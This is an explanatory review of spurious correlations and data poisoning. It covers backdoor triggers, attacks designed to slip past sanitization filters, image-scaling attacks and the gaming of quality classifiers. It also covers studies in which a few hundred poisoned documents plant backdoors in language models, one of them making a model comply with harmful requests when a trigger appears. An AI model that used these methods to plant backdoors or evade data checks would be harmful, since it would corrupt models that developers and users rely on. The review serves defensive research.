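If M/A = 0.04, the cue's weight is at least 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. A majority example on the margin has a score of 1 in favour of its correct label. Reversing its cue lowers the score by at least 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, to −0.2 or below, so the classifier gets it wrong. Copying minority examples changes neither M nor A, but subsampling reduces A, which brings the ratio closer to 1 and the upper limit on the weight closer to zero.

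Sagawa and colleagues also compared the sizes of parameters in their memorisation argument, but they assumed that the core feature was unclear. Nagarajan and colleagues proved their result for linear classifiers whose core features determine the label perfectly, so a network may use a spurious cue even when it doesn't need one.

A statistical skew can do harm without a geometric one, because training stops after a finite time. In the simplest case, the core feature and the cue each take the values +1 and −1, and they agree in a share p of the examples. After training for time t, the ratio of the cue's weight to the core feature's weight is

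(G − H)/(G + H)

where G = ln(1 + 2pt) and H = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t). For p = 0.95, the ratio is 0.37 at t = 100 and still 0.11 at t = 1,000,000. For p = 0.5, it is zero throughout. Oversampling therefore corrects this problem immediately but leaves any geometric skew in place.

A cue that affects accuracy can be hard to find by counting how often it appears with each label. In an experiment with photographs of cats and dogs, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted 99.9% of the training images blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal. Colour and label were uncorrelated, but accuracy fell by at least 20 points when all the test images were green.

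Their explanation involves the difference between an image's blue and green channels. In a blue image, this difference is a slightly darker copy of the photograph. In a green one, it is a negative, with light and dark reversed. A network that recognises cats partly from this difference will do well on blue images and badly on green ones. The label was therefore correlated with a pattern in the difference, but checking colours against labels would not have revealed it. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were green.

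Nagarajan and colleagues also built a set of small photographs with neither kind of skew, by copying every image ten times and adding a different pattern of coloured lines to each copy. A network trained on these images was still not completely robust to changes in the lines. They suspect causes specific to neural networks, although some of their tests also used line brightnesses that were absent from training. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch and colleagues removed every source of spurious correlation they could think of between interpretable factors. Their classifiers still did worse on new kinds of data than on familiar ones, though that gap may have causes other than spurious cues.

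### Which limits matter in practice

The logical part of Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument is a weak objection to practical cleaning. A model can learn labels only if they correlate with something, but a developer who can name the core feature has no reason to balance it. Schwartz and Stanovsky are much more convincing when they argue that balancing features one at a time is not enough, and UrbanCars shows that this applies to images too.

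When the spurious cues are known, the main obstacle is a shortage of data. Subsampling UrbanCars by both cues leaves only 80 of its 8,000 images, which probably explains the low average accuracy of 71.1%. With a third independent cue of the same strength, each class would have on average only half an image in which all three cues were misleading, so subsampling would usually be impossible.

Edited images can fill these empty groups. Li and colleagues swapped backgrounds and objects between the two types of car and trained a separate last layer for each kind of edit. Average accuracy was 96.7%, and it fell by 2.1 points when the background was misleading, 2.7 when the object was, and 5.9 when both were. The method required no group labels, but the researchers had to know both cues to edit them.

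Unknown cues are a more fundamental limit. Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result that no method can correct for shortcuts without assuming something about them in advance, so developers cannot certify a dataset as free of spurious correlations. Experiments by Nagarajan and colleagues show that even perfectly balancing the known cues would not guarantee a robust network. Developers therefore have to test the trained network on data in which the cues change.

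Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another. They advise developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

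## Why data cleaning fails against deliberate attackers

Some of the spurious correlations described so far arose by accident, and researchers planted the others. An attacker can also plant one and design it to survive the cleaning a developer is likely to do.

Many training sets include text and images from the open web or from users, so an attacker may need only a user account to contribute to one. A poison is a training example that an attacker has inserted or altered to change what the model learns. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, distinguish attackers who want to make a model less accurate in general from those who want to install a backdoor, a planted link between a trigger in the input and a response the attacker chose. The trigger could be a coloured patch in a photograph or an odd word in a text. The usual defence is data sanitization, which means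 removing suspicious examples before training.

### A spurious correlation made on purpose

*Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who adds the meaningless word "mb" to positive film comments and labels them negative. The word then correlates with negative labels in the training data, which makes it a spurious feature like the water behind a waterbird. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that the correlation comes entirely from the attacker's distortion of the sample and does not exist outside it.

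The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which a poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. Here, a researcher would add "mb" to positive test comments and count how many the model labels negative. If the rate is 95%, the model's accuracy on positive comments containing "mb" is at most 5%. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no such comments in the test set, and the model behaves normally on other comments, so an ordinary test won't detect the attack. Balancing the training data doesn't help either, because only the attacker uses the word and there is no minority group of counterexamples to balance.

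A trigger can also look natural. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other images then made the trained network more likely to classify them as cats. A dataset could plausibly include some cats in hats, and nothing in the data marks these hats as an attack. ImageNet even contains a trigger that nobody planted, since adding a tennis ball to an image can make a network classify it as "tennis ball".

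Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot tell a trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the clean data or the attack. They found such assumptions behind all the existing defences they examined:

| Assumption | When it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisons differ from clean examples in a network's internal features | The attacker knows about the defence and avoids the difference |
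| The trigger is small or has a particular shape | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poisons do not improve accuracy on clean examples | The poisons have correct labels |
| Features that appear in more examples than the attacker can alter are enough for good accuracy | Accuracy depends on features that appear in only a few examples |

Their own defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define the strength of a feature as

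s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the network's average output on examples with the feature when k of its training examples contain that feature. Strength is thus the effect of one more such example. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, an attacker could use that feature instead, so a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. Removing the examples that contain the strongest feature worked against a range of standard attacks. Measuring strength directly is expensive, however. To illustrate the definition on a small image dataset, the researchers trained 100,000 models.

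### Feasible sets and certificates

Testing a defence against known attacks cannot show that it will withstand a new one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore looked for an upper limit on the damage any attack could do.

In their model, the defender starts with a set D_c of n clean examples. The attacker knows these examples and the defender's method, and adds a set D_p of εn poisons. If ε = 0.03, there are three poisons for every hundred clean examples. The defender chooses a feasible set F, the region in which examples count as acceptable, and trains only on what lies inside it:

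minimise over θ: Σ ℓ(θ; x, y), summed over the examples (x, y) in (D_c ∪ D_p) ∩ F

Steinhardt and colleagues studied two ways of drawing this region. The sphere defence removes every example that is too far from the centre of its class, μ_y, which is the average of the class's examples:

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

The slab defence measures distance only along the line that connects the centres of the two classes.

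A feasible set is fixed if the poisons cannot influence it, as with a list of permitted words or a sphere around the true centre of a class. Nobody knows the true centre in practice, but if an attacker can beat this ideal filter, a real filter is unlikely to do better. A data-dependent set uses centres that the defender calculates from data that includes the poisons.

For a fixed set, the researchers could calculate a certificate, an upper limit on the loss. Take any model θ. The worst an attacker can do to it is to put all the poisons at the acceptable point where its loss is highest, which gives

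U(θ) = (average loss on clean data) + ε × (highest loss anywhere in F)

Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 anywhere in the feasible set. With ε = 0.3, U is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. The defender trains to minimise the combined loss on clean and poisoned examples, so can always do at least as well as this model. Whatever the attacker adds, the loss on the clean examples is at most 0.09.

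The certificate covers every attack of that size, including those nobody has thought of. It holds only if the loss on training data is close to the loss on new data, and if the filter doesn't remove clean examples that matter. The loss must also be convex, which rules out local minima where training could get stuck. Neural networks don't meet this condition, so the certificate doesn't apply to them. The calculation also requires clean data, so it can assess a defence in advance but can't provide a guarantee for a finished model.

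The researchers applied their framework to linear classifiers, using both filters together. The datasets included handwritten 1s and 7s, photographs of dogs and fish, and IMDB film reviews. The table gives test error.

| Dataset | Poisons | No poisons | Fixed set (true centres) | Data-dependent set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30% | 1% | At most 4% in tests; certificate 7% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | 30% | 1% | At most 4% in tests; certificate 10% | 22% |
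| IMDB | 3% | 12% | 23% | Not tested |

On IMDB, even the ideal filter failed against a small number of poisoned examples. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to sentiment, so an attacker has many ways to construct poisoned examples that the filter accepts.

### How poisons move the filter

On the two image datasets, the filter failed only when the defender calculated the centres from poisoned data, which let the poisoned examples influence what counted as normal.

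Suppose a class has 100 clean examples, each described by a single number, with a mean of 0. The defender keeps everything within 3 units of the mean. A filter that uses the true mean accepts values from −3 to 3, so it would remove a poison at 3.9. But if there are 30 poisons at 3.9, the mean of all 130 examples is

(100 × 0 + 30 × 3.9)/130 = 0.9

and the filter accepts values from −2.1 to 3.9. It keeps all 30 poisons and discards any clean examples between −3 and −2.1.

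In this example, poisons can survive only up to 3 × (1 + ε), so 3% poisons would move the limit only from 3 to 3.09. This fits the results on the image datasets, where Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the data-dependent filter against up to 5% poisons. With more dimensions, poisons can also turn the line between the two class centres, so that the slab defence measures distance in the wrong direction.

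### Attacks designed around the filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters on linear classifiers. The filters removed examples that

- were far from the centre of their class;
- were far from it along the line between the centres;
- had a high loss under a model trained on all the data;
- did not fit the main directions of variation in the data; or
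- were far from their nearest neighbours.

These filters stopped every existing attack that the researchers tried. The researchers then developed attacks that took the filters into account. With 3% poisoned data, the new attacks raised test error from 3% to 24% on Enron, a spam-detection dataset of emails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test examples and the defence, which a real attacker might not. The figures are also several years old and are a poor guide to the error to expect from a modern neural network. But the filters failed because they check examples one at a time, while the harm comes from the combined effect of many examples, a weakness that is not limited to these experiments.

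Accidental errors tend to push a model in different directions and largely cancel out. If 750 errors (3% of the 25,000 IMDB reviews) are independent and equally strong, their combined push is typically about √750, or 27, times that of one error. If an attacker coordinates 750 poisoned reviews to push in the same direction, their combined push is 750 times that of one, so each can be mild enough to look normal. Koh and colleagues note that anomaly detectors are well suited to independent errors but not to coordinated ones.

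Discarding high-loss examples can miss poisons, because they don't need to have a high loss under the poisoned model. Stronger regularisation limits the effect of any single example, but it can make an attack more damaging, because the model becomes less able to fit the few poisoned points. The experiments tested only automatic filters, so a human reader might still notice some of these poisons.

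### The cleaning software as a target

An attacker can also exploit weaknesses in the software that prepares the data. Developers of language models often use a small scoring model to decide which web pages are good enough for training. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested three such models, which are supposed to measure educational value. A language model rewrote 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. All three scoring models gave the new versions higher average scores, and about 5–7% of the documents went from rejected to accepted.

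The scores these models learned from are part of the problem. Human annotators scored 100 documents on average 0.77 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 5, than a language model like the one that had supplied the training scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not carry out an attack, but they warn that malicious authors could use this weakness to get their material into training data.

Image-resizing code is another target. Photographs are usually larger than a network's input, so a program shrinks them first. Many resizing algorithms don't give all pixels equal weight. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) explains that an attacker can exploit this to make an image's content change when the program shrinks it. Someone who checks the original files then sees different pictures from the ones the network trains on. Developers can prevent this by choosing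 a suitable algorithm. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) names area scaling, which several image-processing libraries already offer. It also makes sense to inspect images both before and after resizing.

### How few poisons a language model needs

Earlier research on poisoning the initial training (pretraining) of language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%, which would be an unrealistic amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their percentage of the text.

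Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every model size, and with 100 it did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

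The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

A likely reason is that clean text dilutes a backdoor without contradicting it. More Waterbirds images would include more exceptions to the background rule, but more clean text contains no exceptions to the backdoor, because the trigger doesn't appear in it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

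It is hard to find just 250 poisoned documents by filtering. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones were equally long, the largest model's 260 billion training tokens would amount to about 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly flagged just 0.1% of them would flag 155,000 clean documents. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned documents, a person checking the flagged documents would find that only about one in 620 was poisoned.

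The experiments did not show that such a backdoor would survive in a finished chatbot. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

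Later training may remove much of a poison's effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined poisons that resemble public discussion and make a model prefer one named entity to another, without any trigger. When these made up 0.1% of the tokens, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured entity 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on instructions, the gap shrank from 18.6 points to 7.4, about 40% of its original size. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the effect.

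### When filters do catch poisons

Simple filters can work well against attackers who don't try to evade them. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) poisoned less than 0.005% of the tokens in a pretraining dataset so that the dataset's owner could later recognise models trained on it. A standard quality classifier rated every poison as low quality. The researchers hadn't tried to disguise the poisons, so the result shows only that a classifier can catch garbled text. A quality filter might also have caught many of the documents that Souly and colleagues used, which ended in hundreds of random tokens. The experiment with Wikipedia style gives reason to doubt that a classifier would catch well-written poisons.

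Methods for finding accidental correlations can also reveal planted ones. Xuanli He and colleagues searched for triggers with the test statistic that Gardner and colleagues had used to find words linked to a label. If there are two equally common labels and a word appears n times, always with the same label, this statistic, z, equals √n.

He et al. poisoned 20% of each dataset, which is about 13,470 of the 67,349 sentences in their film-review set. A trigger word present in all of those examples would have a z-score of about 116, making it easy to detect. Across four datasets, removing examples that contained words with extreme z-scores eliminated all the poisoned examples with inserted words or sentences. When the trigger was a type of sentence structure, the filter missed about 1% or less of the poisoned examples in three datasets and 26% in the fourth. It also removed up to 26.5% of the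 clean examples.

A poisoning rate of 20% makes the task much easier. With 100 poisons, z would be only 10, which an ordinary word such as "amazing" can reach in a large dataset.

For images, a coreset can leave out the poisons. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, make use of the fact that networks usually learn a trigger quickly and soon become certain about the examples that contain it. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

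H(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), summed over the classes c

If a network gives one of ten classes a probability of 99% and divides the rest equally, H is 0.08. If it gives all ten the same probability, H is 2.30. The method rescales the H values to between 0 and 1 after each pass through the data, averages them over many passes, and keeps the examples with the highest averages. It uses averages because the gap between poisons and clean examples narrows towards the end of training, making a single measurement unreliable.

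For attacks that are harder to detect, the method adds an unlearning step to each pass. This step makes the network less certain about examples with above-average entropy, most of which are clean, and so separates them further from the poisons. The developer then trains a new network on only the selected examples. The method mitigated every backdoor the researchers tested and had little effect on ordinary accuracy. It still assumes that poisons are easier to learn than clean examples, which is the kind of assumption Khaddaj and colleagues describe.

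Wang and Luan's survey describes most defences that act during training as largely ineffective when poisoned examples have correct labels or otherwise look harmless. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues report that a planted preference survived all 11 data-level defences they tested.

### Known sources and checks on the trained model

Filtering can miss poisons, so developers also need to know where their data come from. Recording who supplied each document, and when, lets them judge all the material from one source together. If they find a few poisoned documents from a website, they can remove everything from that site, including poisons that look normal individually. This addresses the weakness that Koh and colleagues exploited, unless the attacker has spread the poisons over many sources.

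Even familiar sources can be unsafe. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison their largest model. Developers therefore have to check whether someone could have altered a source before they copied it.

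The other complement is to examine the model after training. Accuracy tests help little here, because a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Auditors can instead ask the model about its preferences, have another model probe it in long conversations, or search its internals for signs of a backdoor. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining such audits with records of data sources and checks on the dataset as a whole. In their tests, audits of the trained model detected the attack only some of the time and did worse when the planted behaviour depended on a trigger.

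## Why cleaning confuses poisoned examples with rare legitimate ones

Just Train Twice and similar methods repeat training examples that are hard for a network to classify, because many of them belong to minority groups. Many poisoning defences instead delete hard or unusual examples, because some may be poisoned. A rare legitimate image, such as a waterbird on land, can be just as hard to classify as a poisoned one. So repeating hard examples can strengthen an attack, and deleting them can remove the images from which a network learns to ignore backgrounds.

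In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured both effects on Waterbirds and CelebA. They mostly used a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and ran each experiment three times.

### Poisons that resemble a minority group

The researchers tried three attacks:

- In a backdoor attack, the attacker takes images from a large group, adds a white square near one corner and gives them a false label. These poisons made up 1% of the training set.
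- In a subpopulation attack, the attacker gives false labels to images from a large group, without a trigger, to lower accuracy on that group. Here the poisons made up 2%.
- In gradient matching, the attacker makes small changes to images from the smallest group and leaves their labels correct. The aim is to make the network misclassify a few chosen test images. These poisons made up 1%.

In the Waterbirds dataset, the backdoor poisons were about 48 landbirds on land, falsely labelled "waterbird". The smallest legitimate group is 56 waterbirds on land. A network that relies on backgrounds predicts "landbird" for both groups, which contradicts their labels.

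Group labels might not separate poisoned examples from rare legitimate ones. If annotators recorded only the backgrounds and combined them with the existing class labels, the poisoned images would fall into the same group as the real waterbirds on land. Subsampling would then cut the other three groups to 104 images each, raising the poisoned images' share of the data from 1% to 11.5%.

### How amplification helps the attacker

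Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested Just Train Twice and GEORGE, which gives small clusters more influence. The table shows the percentage of each kind of image that each method selected to amplify. CelebA has only one minority group, and the researchers did not report a percentage for landbirds on water with GEORGE.

| Method and dataset | Attack | Poisons | Smallest group | Landbirds on water | Large groups |
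|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 98.5 | 94.6 | 36.9 | 5.0 |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | Subpopulation | 98.2 | 94.6 | 38.7 | 4.8 |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | Gradient matching | 100.0 | 96.2 | 35.3 | 5.4 |
| Just Train Twice, CelebA | Backdoor | 99.9 | 96.7 | – | 9.8 |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 98.5 | 93.4 | – | 12.5 |

In every row, the method selected a larger share of the poisons than of the smallest legitimate group. Just Train Twice then repeated each selected Waterbirds image 100 times. Based on the percentages in the first row, this raised the poisons' share of the training data from 1% to about 11%.

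To measure how much this helped the attacker, the researchers also ran a version in which the poisons stayed in the training set but the method did not amplify them. For the backdoor, the attack success rate is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly without the white square and incorrectly with it. For the subpopulation attack, it is the relative drop in accuracy on the targeted group, and for gradient matching, it is the share of target images that the network misclassifies. All figures are percentages.

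| Method and dataset | Attack | Attack success, poisons not amplified | Attack success, normal method | Worst group, poisons not amplified | Worst group, normal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, CelebA | Backdoor | 0.3 | 97.7 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 0.5 | 20.4 | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 0.4 | 15.8 | 79.3 | 77.3 |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | Subpopulation | 0.8 | 31.4 | 82.3 | 61.6 |
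| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | Gradient matching | 13.3 | 20.0 | 75.9 | 76.1 |

On CelebA, amplification raised the backdoor's success rate from almost zero to almost 100%. Worst-group accuracy was the same in both versions, so a developer who checked only that figure would have seen a successful correction. The other effects are weaker. The gradient-matching attack had five target images in each of three runs, so the difference between 13.3% and 20.0% is one image out of 15. With 100 targets, the rates were 5.6% and 8.6%.

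The Waterbirds result also depends heavily on the poisoning rate, the model and the number of copies. With poisons in only 0.4% of the training set, or about 19 images, the backdoor succeeded 3.5% of the time. With 2%, the average success rate was 59.8%, but the standard deviation across the three runs was 46 points. A ResNet-50 was more vulnerable than a ResNet-18 (70.6% compared with 20.4%). Repeating the selected images 20 times gave a success rate of 66.6%, much higher than repeating them 100 times.

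In the main experiments, the attacker knew which groups were easiest for a network and chose images from them, but this knowledge was not essential. When the attacker picked only a class in CelebA and ignored gender, the backdoor still worked on at least 90.7% of test images. It worked on only 0.1% when all the poisons were photographs of blond men labelled "not blond". A likely reason is that a biased network already classifies blond men as "not blond", so its prediction matches the false label and Just Train Twice has no mistake to amplify.

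In the subpopulation attack on CelebA with 2% poisons, the attack success rate was 0.3% under standard training and 46.8% under Just Train Twice. Just Train Twice also lost most of its benefit at that level, with a worst-group accuracy of 48.2% compared with 45.6% for standard training. With 0.2% poisons, its attack success rate was only 2.4%, and its worst-group accuracy was 83.3% compared with 47.2% for standard training. A developer who expects very few poisons might reasonably accept that risk.

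Backdoors don't always need amplification to work. When Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 1.5% of CIFAR-10 and trained networks without it, accuracy was 86.6% on ordinary images and 19.9% on images with the trigger. Amplification therefore matters most for attacks that would otherwise be too weak to work.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect the same weakness in methods that identify minority examples by how much predictions differ between networks or between stages of training, because networks' predictions also tend to differ on hard examples. They did not test those methods, but they tested AFR, which retrains the last layer with more weight on examples that the first network performs poorly on. With 1% poisons, a subpopulation attack had a success rate of 14.4% under AFR and 5.3% under standard training.

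### How a defence removes the minority group

For the reverse harm, the researchers studied EPIc, a defence introduced in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022). EPIc compares the gradients of training examples, which describe how each example would change the network's parameters. Early in training, the gradients of effective poisons move away from those of their labelled class and differ from one another. EPIc repeatedly drops examples with isolated gradients. The 2022 paper reports that dropping the examples with the highest loss is a worse defence, because it removes more clean examples and misses effective poisons.

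Rare legitimate examples can also have isolated gradients. An image of a waterbird on land trains a network to use the bird's shape, while most other waterbird images also train it to use the water. In the experiments by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, EPIc eventually removed nearly all the poisons, but it removed most of the smallest group at a similar rate. It removed far fewer images from the large groups.

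The researchers compared the ordinary version of EPIc with one that they prevented from removing minority examples. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Attack | Minority examples spared | Ordinary EPIc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Backdoor | 59.0 | 55.8 |
| Waterbirds | Subpopulation | 59.1 | 55.3 |
| Waterbirds | Gradient matching | 50.2 | 43.5 |
| CelebA, 10% of the images | Backdoor | 54.8 | 40.5 |
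| CelebA, 20% | Backdoor | 52.3 | 43.1 |
| CelebA, 50% | Backdoor | 50.3 | 46.4 |
| CelebA, all images | Backdoor | 45.9 | 43.6 |

The largest drop, from 54.8% to 40.5%, occurred on a random tenth of CelebA that had only about 140 blond men. Average accuracy, the usual measure of a defence's side effects, would not have revealed the damage, since it was 93.9% when EPIc spared the minority examples and 94.0% when it did not.

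On the full dataset the drop was only 2.3 points, which is less than the variation between runs. The gap closed mainly because the version that spared minority examples did worse with more data. The differences for the backdoor and subpopulation attacks on Waterbirds are also small compared with the variation between runs. These experiments show that EPIc deletes minority examples, but how much this lowers accuracy is much less certain.

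Similar harm occurred in federated learning, where many users train a network on their own devices and send only parameter updates to a central server. Some defences limit the effect of malicious users by replacing the average of the updates with a median. Using the median lowered worst-group accuracy by 23.7 points compared with averaging, but left average accuracy almost unchanged. A median ignores unusual updates, which may well include those that a minority group needs.

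An earlier study, *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias*, found that many defences gain robustness to poisons at the expense of fairness between subgroups. It proposed measuring this effect whenever researchers evaluate a defence. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) similarly recommends that developers count the false alarms within each legitimate subgroup. On Waterbirds, a filter that deleted all 56 waterbirds on land and no other clean image would have a false alarm rate of 1.2% overall, but 100% in that group.

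### Using both methods together

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested whether a poisoning defence could find the poisons first and leave the minority examples for Just Train Twice to amplify. They used EPIc to list suspected poisons in Waterbirds under the backdoor attack, then prevented Just Train Twice from repeating the listed images. The longer EPIc ran, the more images it listed.

| EPIc stopped after | Attack success | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
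|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 20.4% | 78.0% | 86.7% |
| 3 epochs | 14.8% | 76.5% | 91.9% |
| 5 epochs | 6.7% | 73.4% | 82.8% |
| 7 epochs | 0.9% | 42.3% | 93.4% |
| A perfect list of poisons | 0.5% | 81.4% | 91.0% |

Stopping after five epochs cut the attack success rate by about two thirds and lowered worst-group accuracy by less than five points, a compromise some developers might accept. Reducing attack success below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. The last row shows that the two goals are compatible in principle, since a perfect list of poisoned examples would achieve both, but such a list is difficult to produce.

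The researchers tested only this one pairing of methods. Other defences, such as Zhao and Wressnegger's coreset method, assume that poisons are easy to learn, so they would be more likely to keep hard minority examples. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues argue that such defences fail when an attacker can insert only a few poisons, because a network does not learn these quickly. Their CelebA results fit this argument, since the first network in Just Train Twice misclassified 99.9% of the poisons.

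### What the theorem proves

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues support their experiments with what they call an impossibility result. It concerns methods that look for minority examples by their loss, in a task with two classes and a two-valued spurious feature.

Let p(y, a) be the average probability that the first network gives to the correct label in the group with label y and spurious feature a. The attacker takes images from a group and flips their labels without changing the images. The probabilities of the two classes add up to 1, so the network gives the false label an average probability of

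p*(y, a) = 1 − p(y, a)

The attacker uses the easiest group, whose average probability is p_max. If p_max is 0.95, the poisons have an average of only 0.05. The researchers first show that the poisons' average is below that of every legitimate group:

1 − p_max < p(y, a) for every y and a

To get this result, they assume that p_max is greater than p*(y, a) for every group, reasoning that a realistic attacker can insert only a few poisoned examples. But p*(y, a) equals 1 − p(y, a), so the assumption is the same inequality rearranged. It is still plausible, because with p_max = 0.95 it holds as long as the network gives the correct label an average probability above 0.05 in its worst group.

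The theorem then compares individual examples. Let μ_c and μ_p be the average probabilities that the network gives to the assigned labels of a legitimate group and of the poisons. The theorem assumes that these probabilities have the same variance σ² in both sets, and that the draws of a legitimate example and a poison are independent. For any ε between 0 and 1, if

σ ≤ √(1/√(1 − ε) − 1) × (μ_c − μ_p)/2

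then

P(loss of the legitimate example < loss of the poison) > 1 − ε

The proof takes the point halfway between the two averages and bounds the chance that either example falls on the wrong side of it. Suppose the average probability is 0.45 for the smallest group and 0.05 for the poisons. For the poison to have the higher loss at least 90% of the time (ε = 0.1), the theorem requires a standard deviation of at most 0.047. Nearly all the minority examples would then need probabilities close to 0.45. Real minority groups probably vary more than this, because some waterbirds are much easier to recognise than others.

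The theorem also covers only one of the three attacks, the subpopulation attack. In a backdoor attack, the white square changes the image, so p*(y, a) need not equal 1 − p(y, a). In gradient matching, the labels are correct, so the poisons don't fit the theorem's description either. The striking CelebA result came from a backdoor attack, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that poisons usually have a higher loss than minority examples, not that the two are indistinguishable. A rule that amplifies every example above some loss will therefore amplify the poisons whenever it amplifies the minority group. But if the poisons had the highest losses, a developer could delete the hardest examples and amplify the next hardest. Dharmasiri and colleagues did something similar when they left out the hardest 3% of images to avoid mislabelled ones. The theorem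 does not rule out this approach, though it would fail if the losses of poisons and minority examples overlapped, as they probably do in practice.

### Rare features and planted features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no defence can tell a trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions. Their argument is broader than the theorem because it is not limited to loss. Besides their examples of hats and tennis balls, they cite a finding that adding antlers to other CIFAR-10 images makes networks more likely to classify them as deer. Antlers are a legitimate feature of deer, but an attacker could use them exactly like a trigger.

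*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) gives theoretical support for this view. It concludes that, under realistic assumptions, no universal detector can work without knowledge of the attacker if there are infinitely many possible training examples. Individual backdoors may still be detectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through training data lack the protection of a cryptographic secret, given certain assumptions about what the defender can compute and observe. However, the paper assumes that the defender has full access to the trained model, whereas a developer cleaning data must decide what to remove before the final training run.

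Khaddaj and colleagues tested their defence, which assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, against eight versions of backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. The defence removed the most suspicious 10% of the images, or 20% in one case. In all eight, accuracy on images with the trigger rose to between 83% and 85%, from as low as 10.7%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

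The assumption failed at first in one of the eight versions. With 5% of the images poisoned, networks trained on half the data had already learned the trigger so well that one more poisoned image made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training the networks on only 30% of the data solved the problem.

This defence could also mistake a minority group for an attack. Khaddaj and colleagues give the appearance of a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because one more photograph of the breed quickly improves accuracy on it. When 1.5% of the images were poisoned and the defence removed 10%, at least 85% of the removed images were clean. Removing 10% of the Waterbirds dataset could eliminate every image with a misleading background. The researchers did not measure accuracy on separate groups, so it is unclear whether accuracy would fall most on rare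 kinds of image.

### A small trusted set

A developer can supply the missing assumption by providing examples known to be clean. Some defences use a base set of 10 to 1,000 such examples and look for training data that differ from it. The base set usually contains each group in the same proportion as the training set, so it has few examples from minority groups. A random set of 100 Waterbirds images would contain on average just one waterbird on land, which would give the defence little evidence that the other waterbirds on land in the training set are legitimate.

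Such defences also discard many clean examples. *RPP* (2026) compares detection methods on ten attacks, and two of the methods, CT and ASSET, use a base set. CT found between 22.1% and 95.2% of the poisons, depending on the attack, and ASSET found between 52.9% and 93.0%. Both wrongly flagged at least 4.3% of the clean examples on every attack. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, even flagging 4.3% of the clean examples means discarding about five of them for every poison.

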